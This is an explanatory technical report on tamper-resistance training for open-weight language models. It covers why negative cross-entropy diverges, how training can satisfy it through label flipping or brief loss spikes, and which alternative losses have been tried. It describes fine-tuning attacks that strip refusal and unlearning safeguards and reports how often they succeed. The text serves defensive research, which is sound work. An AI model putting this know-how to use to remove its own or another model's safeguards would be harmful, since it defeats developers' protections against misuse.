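# Negative cross-entropy as a tamper-resistance loss: why it fails to converge, how models exploit it, and what has been tried instead

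## What tamper-resistance training is and how its loss works

Tamper-resistance training prepares a neural network, usually a large language model, so that its safeguards survive later changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers publish these weights, making the model "open-weight", and anyone who has them can train the model further. A short run of extra training on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, often stops the model from refusing harmful requests or restores knowledge the developer had tried to remove. Researchers call such changes tampering.

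In tamper-resistance training, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack before release, scores the attacked model on harmful material, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model scores worse. Much depends on the loss function used for scoring. The obvious choice is negative cross-entropy, which is the attacker's own loss with its sign flipped. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell et al., 2023) introduced it for this purpose. Training with this loss can diverge, and the model can satisfy the objective by making the attacker's loss very high for a few steps and low afterwards.

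### The attacker and the defender

Publishing a model's weights takes away most of the developer's usual controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can switch off any external filter, nobody can monitor use centrally, and nobody can recall the copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered its users to excess, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The developer has to build any remaining protection into the weights before release, without knowing which attack will come, and cannot revise it in copies already downloaded.

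*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited budget. This attacker might fine-tune for 500 steps, where each step updates the weights once using one batch of examples (64 in most of the paper's tests). The paper also assumes that the attacker won't spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since at that price it would be simpler to train a model with no safeguard. Some limit like this is unavoidable because, as Casper and colleagues argue, anyone with enough data and steps can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the work more onerous. It is unclear how onerous a defence can make it, as they note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

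Henderson and colleagues turned "onerous" into a quantity. Give the attacker *n* harmful examples and a fixed budget for searching over fine-tuning procedures. Then compare the best result from the released model with the best result from a network whose weights start out random:

gain(*n*) = best score from the released model − best score from a random start

If the gain is zero or less, the attacker has saved no data by downloading the model. A matching measure for compute holds performance fixed and counts the training needed to reach it. This standard is very hard to meet for language models, and Tamirisa and colleagues ask the more modest question of how much harmful ability returns within a set number of training steps.

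Besides fine-tuning, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and backdoors as forms of tampering. A defence that simulates only fine-tuning during training gives no direct assurance against the others.

### Cross-entropy and entropy

A language model reads some text and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the scores are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

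*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Cross-entropy measures how poorly those probabilities predict the actual next token. It is −log *p*(correct token), averaged over the tokens of a text, and fine-tuning lowers it. Entropy, −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, measures how spread out the probabilities are and doesn't depend on which token is correct. All logarithms are natural.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and the right answer is "dog". If the model gives "cat" a logit of 5 and the others 0, then since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1, the probabilities are 148.4/150.4, or 0.987, for "cat" and 1/150.4, or 0.0066, for each of the others. The cross-entropy is −log 0.0066, or about 5.01. The entropy is 0.987 × 0.013 plus twice 0.0066 × 5.01, or about 0.08. The other rows of this table use different logits.

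| Prediction | Logits (cat, dog, fish) | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0, 5, 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Confident and wrong | 5, 0, 0 | 5.01 | 0.08 |
| More confident, still wrong | 10, 0, 0 | 10.00 | 0.001 |
| Uniform | 0, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The confident predictions with a logit of 5 have the same entropy whether they are right or wrong, but cross-entropy is much higher for the wrong ones and grows without bound as confidence in the wrong answer increases. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size (log 3 ≈ 1.10 here). Cross-entropy also equals this value at that point, whichever token is correct.

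Much of this work uses Llama-3, Meta's family of open-weight models. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy of its next-token predictions is log 128,256 ≈ 11.76. A model that gives every token equal probability has a cross-entropy of 11.76 on any text. If the cross-entropy on harmful text is well above that, the model gives the correct tokens less probability, on average, than uniform guessing would, and it isn't obviously safer than a model that guesses uniformly.

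### The two loops

Tamper-resistance training has an inner loop, which simulates the attack, and an outer loop, which trains the defence. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer first applies an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random vectors. Each outer step then goes roughly as follows.

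1. Copy the current weights and choose an attack, meaning a dataset and a learning rate (the size of each update).
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, minimising cross-entropy as a real attacker would. The weights along the way form the attack trajectory, and the weights at any one step are a checkpoint.
3. At a sample of checkpoints, for instance every fourth, compute the tamper-resistance loss on harmful examples that the simulated attacker has not seen.
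4. Go back to the original weights and compute a retain loss on ordinary data.
5. Combine the gradients of the two losses, update the original weights, and throw the attacked copy away.

In the hazardous-knowledge setting, training ran for 750 outer steps. The simulated attacker got 80% of the harmful data, and the other 20% was kept for scoring. The data was split because a defence that only spoiled learning on particular passages would do little against an attacker with different passages on the same subject.

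Write θ for the released weights, *A*(θ) for the weights after an attack, *R* for the retain loss and *T* for the tamper-resistance loss. The defender then minimises

*R*(θ) + λ · E[ *T*(*A*(θ)) ]

where E is an average over simulated attacks and λ sets how much tamper resistance counts against ordinary ability. (TAR puts a weight on *R* too, but fixes it at 1.) In TAR, *R* is the cross-entropy on ordinary text plus a penalty for letting the model's internal activations drift from where they stood before this phase. What matters most in the formula is where each term looks: *R* at the weights the developer will release, and *T* at weights that only an attacker would ever use. Ordinary unlearning, by contrast, tries to remove the harmful knowledge at θ and takes no account of what training might do next.

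The formula does not specify *T*. If *T* is negative cross-entropy, the defender lowers the probability of the correct harmful token. If *T* is negative entropy, the defender flattens the attacked model's predictions, regardless of which token is correct.

### Meta-learning in reverse

The nested loops come from meta-learning, which has the opposite aim. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted a model that would be "easy to fine-tune". Their algorithm, MAML, takes one or a few gradient steps on the loss *L* of each of many tasks, then adjusts the starting weights θ to make the losses after those steps small. With a single step of size α, it minimises the sum over tasks of *L*(θ − α∇*L*(θ)).

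A tamper-resistant model's weights must be a poor starting point for one kind of training. Meta-learning seeks weights that end up close to optimal after further training, and Tamirisa and colleagues describe tamper-resistance training as instead seeking weights that end up far from optimal after the attack.

MAML can use the same loss in its inner and outer loops, and because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, the outer loop's objective has a lower bound. Negating cross-entropy to train for tamper resistance removes that bound. However, the defender can use a different loss in the outer loop, which makes it possible to search for a better *T*.

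MAML and tamper-resistance training also need inner loops of different lengths. MAML is meant to produce good performance after very few steps, so a short inner loop suits it. A defender wants performance to stay bad for as long as the attacker can keep training, which calls for a longer one. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer in a 1,000-step test. However, long inner loops require a lot of computation, and the exact calculation becomes impractical at the scale of a language model.

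### The first-order approximation

To improve θ, the defender needs to know how *T*(*A*(θ)) changes when θ changes. Suppose the attack is one step of size α on a cross-entropy loss *C*, so that *A*(θ) = θ − α∇*C*(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient the defender wants is

(*I* − α∇²*C*(θ)) · ∇*T*(*A*(θ))

Here *I* is the identity matrix and ∇²*C* is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss, which determines how the attacker's step would change if the starting weights were different. A 64-step attack gives a product of 64 such brackets, each evaluated at its own checkpoint.

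Software can compute this product without writing out the matrices, but it needs the attacker's optimisation path. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) explains that the whole path has to stay in memory, which soon becomes intractable as the number of steps grows. For a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each, 64 checkpoints take up about a terabyte, more than the 640 gigabytes on the eight graphics processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used for training. Over long attacks, the final weights also depend less and less on the starting ones, so even the exact gradient shrinks.

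The first-order approximation replaces every bracket with the identity. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes running the inner loop, taking the gradient at the final weights, and applying it to the starting weights as though it had been computed there. In effect, this treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ. TAR uses this approximation. Even so, it has to add up the gradients checkpoint by checkpoint, because holding all the calculations in memory at once was infeasible.

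A defender might well want the missing term, −α∇²*C*(θ) · ∇*T*(*A*(θ)), because it carries information about how to change the starting weights so that the attacker's steps lead somewhere less useful to the attacker. Without it, the defender learns only how to move the starting weights so that the same shift ends at a point that is worse for the attacker. The resulting bias in the gradient is irreducible, according to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024).

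In ordinary meta-learning, ignoring the second derivatives seems to matter little. On a small image-recognition benchmark, Finn and colleagues got 48.1% accuracy with this approximation and 48.7% without it when the model saw one example per class. With five examples, both versions got 63.1%, and the approximation sped up the computation by about a third. They suggest that networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero. These results are not a safe guide to tamper resistance, because the networks had only four convolutional layers, they adapted in very few steps, and the approximation was used to help a model learn rather than to prevent it from learning. Assuming that a language model moves only a short distance over 64 steps is a much bigger assumption.

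### How researchers measure success

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, so that the test would not be a manual. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a successful defence keeps the model close to that score after the attack. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because a model can know the facts and be unable to put them together.

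The difference in score between a useless defence and a perfect one varies a good deal by subject. With no defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Tamirisa and colleagues defended, scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions but only 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the difference is about 22 points.

When the safeguard is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, researchers count harmful answers. Tamirisa and colleagues use prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and report the share that succeed. For the ordinary refusal-trained Llama model, that share rose from 14.7% before fine-tuning attacks to an average of 72.5% after them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a testing toolkit, uses StrongREJECT, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and on how specific and convincing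 it is.

These figures have to be read alongside a measure of general ability, since a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. The common measures are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades conversations. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues excluded the related subjects from MMLU, and the undefended model scored 67.3% on the rest. With λ at 1, their defended model scored 62.5% on those remaining subjects and 39.9% on WMDP after attack. With λ at 4, the scores fell to 54.7% and 35.2%. With the initial safeguard alone and no simulated attacks, the model scored 27.3% on WMDP before tampering and 61.6% afterwards.

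Studies differ on when to measure a model's ability and how to combine results across attacks, and both choices affect how good a defence looks. Tamirisa and colleagues measure ability before the attack, reasoning that keeping the model useful afterwards is the attacker's problem, and average results over as many as 26 attacks. Hossain and colleagues measure ability both before and after. Their main comparison counts only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a related exam, by no more than a tenth. For each type of attack, they try 40 configurations and report the most harmful. The worst case is more informative than the average for judging a release, because an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one configuration that works.

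## Negating the attacker's loss: the 2022 method and its label-flipping flaw

Henderson and colleagues introduced the negated loss to tamper-resistance training with Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), which they first presented at a workshop in 2022. They tested MLAC on a very small text classifier, where it almost completely blocked the target task, which had only two labels. But they also saw that a model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong label, and when there are only two labels, an attacker can flip the wrong one to get the right one.

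### Censoring without simulated fine-tuning

Part of MLAC comes from earlier work on privacy and fairness. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted a network's internal representation of its input to reveal nothing about a sensitive attribute such as gender. They trained an encoder to produce the representation and an adversary to predict the attribute from it. The adversary minimizes its cross-entropy, while the encoder minimizes the negative of that cross-entropy. Other terms in the encoder's loss keep the representation useful, because otherwise the encoder could produce the same output for every input.

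In this method the encoder only has to defeat the adversary it is training against, which may not represent a later attacker well. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained text models until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the finished representations still predicted the writers' demographic attributes substantially better than chance.

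*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) found similar leaks in a network that classified faces by gender. An attacker could infer race from the network's uncensored representations with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common answer. Censoring lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.3%, but it rose to 59.4% when the attacker first learned to convert censored representations into something like uncensored ones. Putting more weight on censoring made race easier to infer. These attackers did not change the encoder, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it.

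### How MLAC works

MLAC adds simulated fine-tuning before computing the adversary's loss. The network has a shared body, which turns text into features, and two output layers, or heads. One head is for the desired task, which the defender wants to keep, and the other, the adversarial head, is for the harmful task. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Copy the body, attach the adversarial head, and fine-tune both on harmful data for *K* steps, using a learning rate that is itself trained.
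2. At each of the *K* checkpoints, compute the cross-entropy on a separate batch of harmful data. Call these losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K.
3. Compute the desired-task loss, ℓ_d, without the simulated attack.
4. Update the original body to lower ℓ_d − (1/*K*) Σₖ ℓₖ.
5. Update the adversarial head's starting weights and the attack's learning rate to lower (1/*K*) Σₖ ℓₖ.
6. Update the desired-task head to lower ℓ_d.

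In the earlier notation, *R* is ℓ_d, *T* is negative cross-entropy averaged over every checkpoint, and λ is 1. Step 5 keeps the simulated attacker strong. Without it, the defender might score well only because the attack began with a bad head or an unsuitable learning rate. The average in step 4 gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a very high loss at one checkpoint can offset low losses at the others. This matters for the early loss spike in language models, which a later section covers.

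Henderson and colleagues implemented the two loops with a software library that differentiates through inner-loop training, so the update to the body can use the full gradient instead of TAR's first-order approximation. This was feasible because their model was BERT-tiny, a small version of Google's BERT language model with about four million weights.

### The experiment on biographies

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Predicting profession was the desired task. Predicting gender was treated as the harmful task, partly because systems that infer demographic traits from text could help a government persecute a minority.

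At first the gender task was too easy to be a useful test. A model with random starting weights learned it to over 90% accuracy from only 10 examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their", then ran MLAC for 50,000 training steps.

The attacker received 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies from outside the MLAC training set. For each attack, a search program tried 50 fine-tuning configurations, varying the learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of biographies, for a total of 300 fine-tuning runs per model and dataset size. They also let the attacker choose the best configuration using the whole evaluation set, although a real attacker with 20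 examples would have no comparable data. This favours the attacker, which makes MLAC's result more convincing.

After these attacks, the MLAC model predicted gender about as well as a randomly initialised model given the same data, at all four dataset sizes. By the standard of the previous section, the attacker gained almost nothing by downloading it. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 55% and 80%, so the advantage MLAC had to remove was at most about 25 percentage points. The model could still predict professions, and did so better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, as expected, since MLAC trains on the profession task throughout.

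The simulated attack was essential. With *K* = 0 and no adjustment of the output layer, MLAC reduces to the method of Edwards and Storkey, which had no apparent effect on the attacker's performance after fine-tuning. With *K* = 16, the attacker's accuracy stayed close to that of the random model even in real attacks of up to 1,000 steps, about 60 times as long as the simulated one. In TAR's experiments on a much larger model, described earlier, resisting longer attacks required longer inner loops.

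Every attack in the experiment fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biographies. Henderson and colleagues left for later work whether the blocking would extend to related datasets and whether it would withstand methods that train small added components instead of the model's own weights. They also did not test whether people could still fine-tune the blocked model for new, harmless tasks, which is a major reason to publish weights.

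### How flipped labels satisfy the loss

The defender in MLAC wants the attacked model to have no information about gender. Such a model should give each label a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. But the negated loss rewards higher cross-entropy, and a model can get a much higher value by identifying the right label and then predicting the other one. Henderson and colleagues called this a "degenerate optimum" and pointed out that it leaks information about the harmful task.

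The table shows four possible models at the end of a simulated attack, assuming half of the biographies describe women and half describe men. Each pair of logits gives the scores for "woman" and "man", in that order. The last column gives the loss after the repair described below.

| Attacked model | Logits, woman's biography | Logits, man's biography | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after refitting |
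|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| No information | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always "man" | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1.55 | 0.69 |
| Wrong every time | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3.05 | 0.002 |

The model in the last row gives the right label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 0.047, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.047, or 3.05. This is the best defence of the four by the negated loss, but it offers no protection, because an attacker who checks one labelled biography will find that the answers are reversed and can then swap them and be right every time. Raising the logit from 3 to 10 would increase the cross-entropy to about 10 and leave the attacker's task just as easy.

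The repair is to let the simulated attacker correct its output layer before the defender computes the loss. At every checkpoint, Henderson and colleagues multiply the logits by a small matrix *W*, chosen to make the cross-entropy on the scoring batch as low as possible, with every entry between −1 and 1. They call this calibration, or head adjustment. For the model that is wrong every time, the best choice is

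*W* = [−1, 1; 1, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This turns the logits (0, 3) into (3, −3), which favours the right label by 6, and the cross-entropy falls to log(1 + exp(−6)), or 0.002. The flipped model now scores exactly as badly for the defender as the model that is right every time. The model that always answers "man" drops to 0.69, the score of a model with no information, which is what it is.

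Refitting also limits what the defender can gain. In a two-class task, setting every entry of *W* to zero makes the logits equal and the loss log 2, or about 0.69. The best *W* must do at least this well, so the refitted loss can never exceed this value, however extreme the model's original answers. Without refitting, the loss has no upper limit, which contributes to the divergence explained in the next section.

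When Henderson and colleagues pooled the results for inner loops of different lengths, they found that refitting "may mildly improve blocking on average". One possible reason for the small gain is that MLAC already trains the adversarial head to lower the harmful loss. If the body learned to give reversed answers, that head could learn to reverse them back, leaving little for the extra refitting to correct. The small gain therefore doesn't show that label flipping is harmless in methods whose simulated attacker is weaker.

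Researchers on private representations had described the same fault four years earlier. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while hiding which of 30 people had written them. They noted that a network could make the adversary's loss arbitrarily high by making the adversary confidently wrong, and that no defender needs an adversary to do worse than random guessing. They therefore set the target at the cross-entropy of a random guesser, so training lowers the adversary's loss when it rises above that level.

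Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compared the negated loss with one that maximises the adversary's entropy. On a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, a new adversary could predict gender with 80% accuracy from the original data and 80.2% after training with the negated loss, so that training had not hidden gender at all. After entropy training, accuracy was 72.7%. The difference was much smaller on a larger income dataset, where accuracy was 67.7% with the negated loss and 65.5% with entropy training. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of label flipping, since the two objectives also differ in how well training converges. More recent privacy work, such as *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), also pushes the adversary towards a uniform prediction.

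### From two labels to a whole vocabulary

Label flipping is most severe with two classes, because ruling out one label identifies the other. A language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens, so ruling out one barely narrows down which is right.

A model with a large vocabulary also has an easier way to reach a high loss. In the table above, the model that always answers "man" is right half the time, so its loss is only about half that of the flipped model. A language model can predict the same token at every position, and if that token never occurs in the harmful text, the model is always wrong. Its loss can then grow without limit, even though its predictions contain no information about the right token. High cross-entropy is therefore weaker evidence of flipped answers in a language model than in a two-class model.

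The negated loss still doesn't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that is concealing it. Roy and Boddeti give an example with three classes, where the first is correct. One model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another's are 0.33 for every class. The cross-entropy is −log 0.33, or 1.11, for both, but only the first model favours some classes over others. Similarly, a language model that always ranked the right token last would have a very high loss, but an attacker could recover the right answer by picking the lowest-ranked token.

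Refitting the output layer is much harder at this scale. *W* has four entries when there are two labels, but a full matrix for Llama-3's vocabulary would have about 16 billion, twice the number of weights in the model that Tamirisa and colleagues defended. The defender would also have to find a new matrix at every checkpoint. A restricted version, such as one scaling factor per token, would take less compute but could not undo every rearrangement of the answers.

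MLAC's success on biographies may not carry over to language models either. Its two tasks had separate heads, so the defender could spoil gender prediction without directly changing the layer that predicted professions. A language model uses a single output layer for everything, and text about a dangerous subject is mostly ordinary words. Raising the loss on that text can therefore damage ordinary writing, which the retain loss has to counteract.

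Later work also uses much larger models. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2026), a project with a similar name, uses Llama-2-7b-chat, which has more than a thousand times as many weights as BERT-tiny. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that MLAC needed substantial modifications before they could apply it to language models. A later section gives the results of their adapted version.

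## Why maximising cross-entropy fails to converge

Negative cross-entropy gives training no place to stop. However wrong the attacked model is, it can always become more wrong, and the gradient keeps pushing it that way at nearly full strength. Tamirisa and colleagues list divergence as a fault of this objective, separate from the early loss spike. The argument has four steps:

1. Cross-entropy has no upper bound.
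2. Its negative therefore has no minimum for training to reach.
3. The push on the logits does not fade as the loss rises.
4. In a deep network, that lasting push can make training unstable.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the formula for cross-entropy for any model. Step 4 depends on the network, the optimiser and the computer's arithmetic, so it needs experimental evidence.

### Three outcomes called divergence

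Papers use "divergence" for three outcomes that don't always occur together:

- The arithmetic breaks. Some calculation returns not-a-number (NaN), the value computers give for undefined results such as zero times infinity. NaN soon spreads to all the weights, and the run is over.
- The loss grows endlessly. Every number is still valid, but the loss and usually the weights keep growing and never settle.
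- The model becomes useless for ordinary work. This can happen while the loss on harmful data is finite and even fairly modest.

Weights that grow without limit may do little damage for a long time if they matter only for harmful text. A ruined model is easier to notice. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this outcome catastrophic collapse. They studied it in unlearning, where the developer raises the loss on chosen data directly, without a simulated attack. This method, known as gradient ascent, amounts to minimising negative cross-entropy. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then made it unlearn some of the authors. Its score on other tasks quickly fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

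*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) applied gradient ascent to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Within about ten steps, the model's loss on the data it was supposed to retain reached the hundreds, far above the 11.76 that uniform guessing would give.

### No minimum, and a push that never fades

Cross-entropy has no upper bound. It rises by log 2, or about 0.69, each time the probability of the correct token halves, and the probability can keep halving forever because softmax never makes it exactly zero. *BLADE* (2026), another unlearning paper, gives this lack of a bound as a reason why objectives that maximise cross-entropy often end in collapse.

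Training can be stable even when the loss has no minimum, as is often the case in ordinary training. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower its cross-entropy further by scaling up its weights, and the loss would reach zero only if the weights were infinite. Training still stabilises in practice because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

To see why the gradient doesn't fade in the other direction, write the loss in terms of the logits:

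−log *p*(correct) = −*z*(correct) + log Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Now raise one logit, *zᵢ*, very slightly. The second term rises at the rate exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*), which is the softmax probability *pᵢ*. The first term changes only if *i* is the correct token, and then it falls at a rate of 1. Writing *yᵢ* for the label, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the gradient is

∂(cross-entropy)/∂*zᵢ* = *pᵢ* − *yᵢ*

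The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probability minus the label. An attacker moves the logits against this gradient, and the defender, who has flipped the sign of the loss, moves them along it.

In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "fish", where "dog" was right, the logits (5, 0, 0) gave a loss of 5.01. The gradient there is 0.987 for "cat", −0.993 for "dog" and 0.007 for "fish", so the defender's update raises "cat" and lowers "dog". Logits of (10, 0, 0) roughly double the loss to 10.00, but the gradient hardly changes, at almost exactly 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". When the model was confidently right, the gradient for "dog" was only −0.013.

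With two classes, the prediction depends only on the margin *m*, which is the logit of the right label minus the logit of the wrong one. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−*m*)). As the margin falls, the cross-entropy rises at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(*m*)), which is the slope in the table.

| Margin | Probability of the right label | Cross-entropy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
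| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 20.0 | 1.00 |

Suppose each training step moves the margin by a tenth of the slope of the loss. The defender can push the margin from −5 to −20 in about 150 steps, while ordinary training, which pushes the margin up, would need about five billion steps to get from 5 to 20. The defender's 150 steps achieve almost nothing, because the right label's probability was already below 1% at the start.

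The same formula misdirects training when the loss is averaged over many tokens, because the gradient is largest on the tokens the model already gets wrong and smallest on those it still knows. If the model gives a correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.01. If the probability is close to zero, the size is close to 1, about a hundred times as large.

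The average loss can be high even when the model still predicts most tokens well. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 have a loss of 500 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the average is 5.1, the same as if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.6%. Real models can also be very uneven. Yin and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to the one-billion-parameter Llama. The resulting models gave correct tokens an average probability of between 0.29 and 0.83, but their least likely correct tokens had probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹³. Most of those methods use losses whose gradients fade as the correct token becomes less likely, so negative cross-entropy could produce even greater extremes.

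### From a steady push to an unstable run

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attribute the instability to growing gradients. Their method, SOPHON, is designed to stop people from fine-tuning image classifiers and image generators for restricted tasks. Like TAR, it simulates attacks and uses the first-order approximation. They reason that gradient descent converges stably only if the gradient shrinks as training proceeds. The cross-entropy gradient grows with the error, so they conclude that training to increase the error will easily diverge.

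This explains the failure to converge, but it doesn't fully explain an explosion. The slope in the table grows about 150-fold between margins of 5 and −5, but can grow by less than 1% after that. The gradient with respect to any single logit can't exceed 1 in size, and the length of the gradient vector can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Because the gradient is bounded but never fades, it produces steady growth.

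Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. When the forgotten examples are few and nearly unrelated to each other, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. They think some drift of this kind may be unavoidable in unlearning, but they object to its speed. With their own loss, which a later section covers, the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

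*Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) instead attributes exploding gradients to the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's probability, −1/*p*, which explodes as *p* approaches zero. But training changes the probability only through the logits, and the derivative of the probability with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two derivatives gives −(1 − *p*), so the explosion cancels out before it reaches the weights, at least in exact arithmetic. At *p* = 0.001, for example, the two factors are −1,000 and 0.000999, and their product is −0.999.

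#### Growth through the layers

Deep networks can amplify a steady logit gradient. The gradient for the last layer's weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the activations entering that layer. For earlier layers, the chain rule also multiplies it by the weights of the layers above. As those weights grow, so do the gradients below them, so the weights then grow faster.

A toy network shows how much depth matters. It takes the number 1 as input and multiplies it by one weight per layer, and the margin is minus the result. All weights start at 1, so the margin starts at −1. If we treat the slope as exactly 1 and use a step size of 0.1, each update increases every weight by a tenth of the product of the other weights.

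| Layers | Margin after 10 steps | Margin after 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| 2 | −6.7 | −25.5 |
| 3 | −230 | about −3 × 10⁴¹ |

The margin grows linearly with one layer, exponentially with two, and faster still with three. By step 17, the three-layer margin exceeds the largest number that 32-bit floating point can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The gradient at the logit was 1 throughout.

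Real networks are more complicated, partly because language models rescale their activations between layers. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result for multilayer perceptrons, the plain feedforward networks that make up a large part of a language model. If gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the logits must grow without limit. If the activations entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit too. If those activations don't stay bounded, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to infinity, so it doesn't prove that a given run will diverge.

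Garg and colleagues also measured the growth when they made Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn a tenth of TOFU by training small added matrices instead of its own weights. Over 1,000 steps, the size of the gradient in the feedforward layers grew exponentially to about 100,000, even though the run used a retain loss. When they passed the added matrices through a bounded function, it stayed between about 10 and 100. Each addition to the model's weights is the product of two trained matrices, so the gradient for one depends on the size of the other, as in the two-layer toy network. This may explain part of the growth, though Garg and colleagues did not test it.

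#### Squared error

Deng and colleagues' explanation works better for image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images by predicting the noise ε that someone has added. The usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction ε̂ and the real noise, and its gradient is

∂(squared error)/∂ε̂ᵢ = 2(ε̂ᵢ − εᵢ)

Squared error has no upper bound either, so its negative has no minimum. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, its gradient grows in proportion to the error, without limit. With a step size of 0.1, each update applied directly to the prediction multiplies the error by 1.2, so after 50 updates the error is about 9,100 times its original size. Minimising negated squared error can thus make the error grow exponentially even if the layers below don't change.

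#### The optimiser and the arithmetic

These calculations assume plain gradient descent, where a gradient twice as large gives a step twice as long. SOPHON uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Adam's steps therefore have roughly the same length whether the gradients are large or small, which weakens the explanation in *SOPHON*.

Adam doesn't give the loss a minimum, however. If a weight's gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam moves that weight by about one learning rate per step. At SOPHON's default settings, 800 steps of 0.0003 could move a weight by 0.24, a large change in a network where many weights are only a few hundredths. Adam's running estimate of gradient size also lags, so when gradients jump, the next few steps can be several times longer than usual. That would fit a loss that changes abruptly after a stable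 period.

Large logits can produce invalid numbers. In the common 16-bit format, exp(*z*) overflows to infinity once *z* is above about 11, and in 32 bits once it is above about 88. Well-written software avoids this by subtracting the largest logit first, but a very unlikely token's probability can still round to zero. If the program then takes the logarithm as a separate step, the loss is infinite. The two factors that cancelled above become infinity and zero, and their product is NaN. A single NaN in Adam's running estimates for a weight makes every later update to that weight NaN.

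### SOPHON's failed runs

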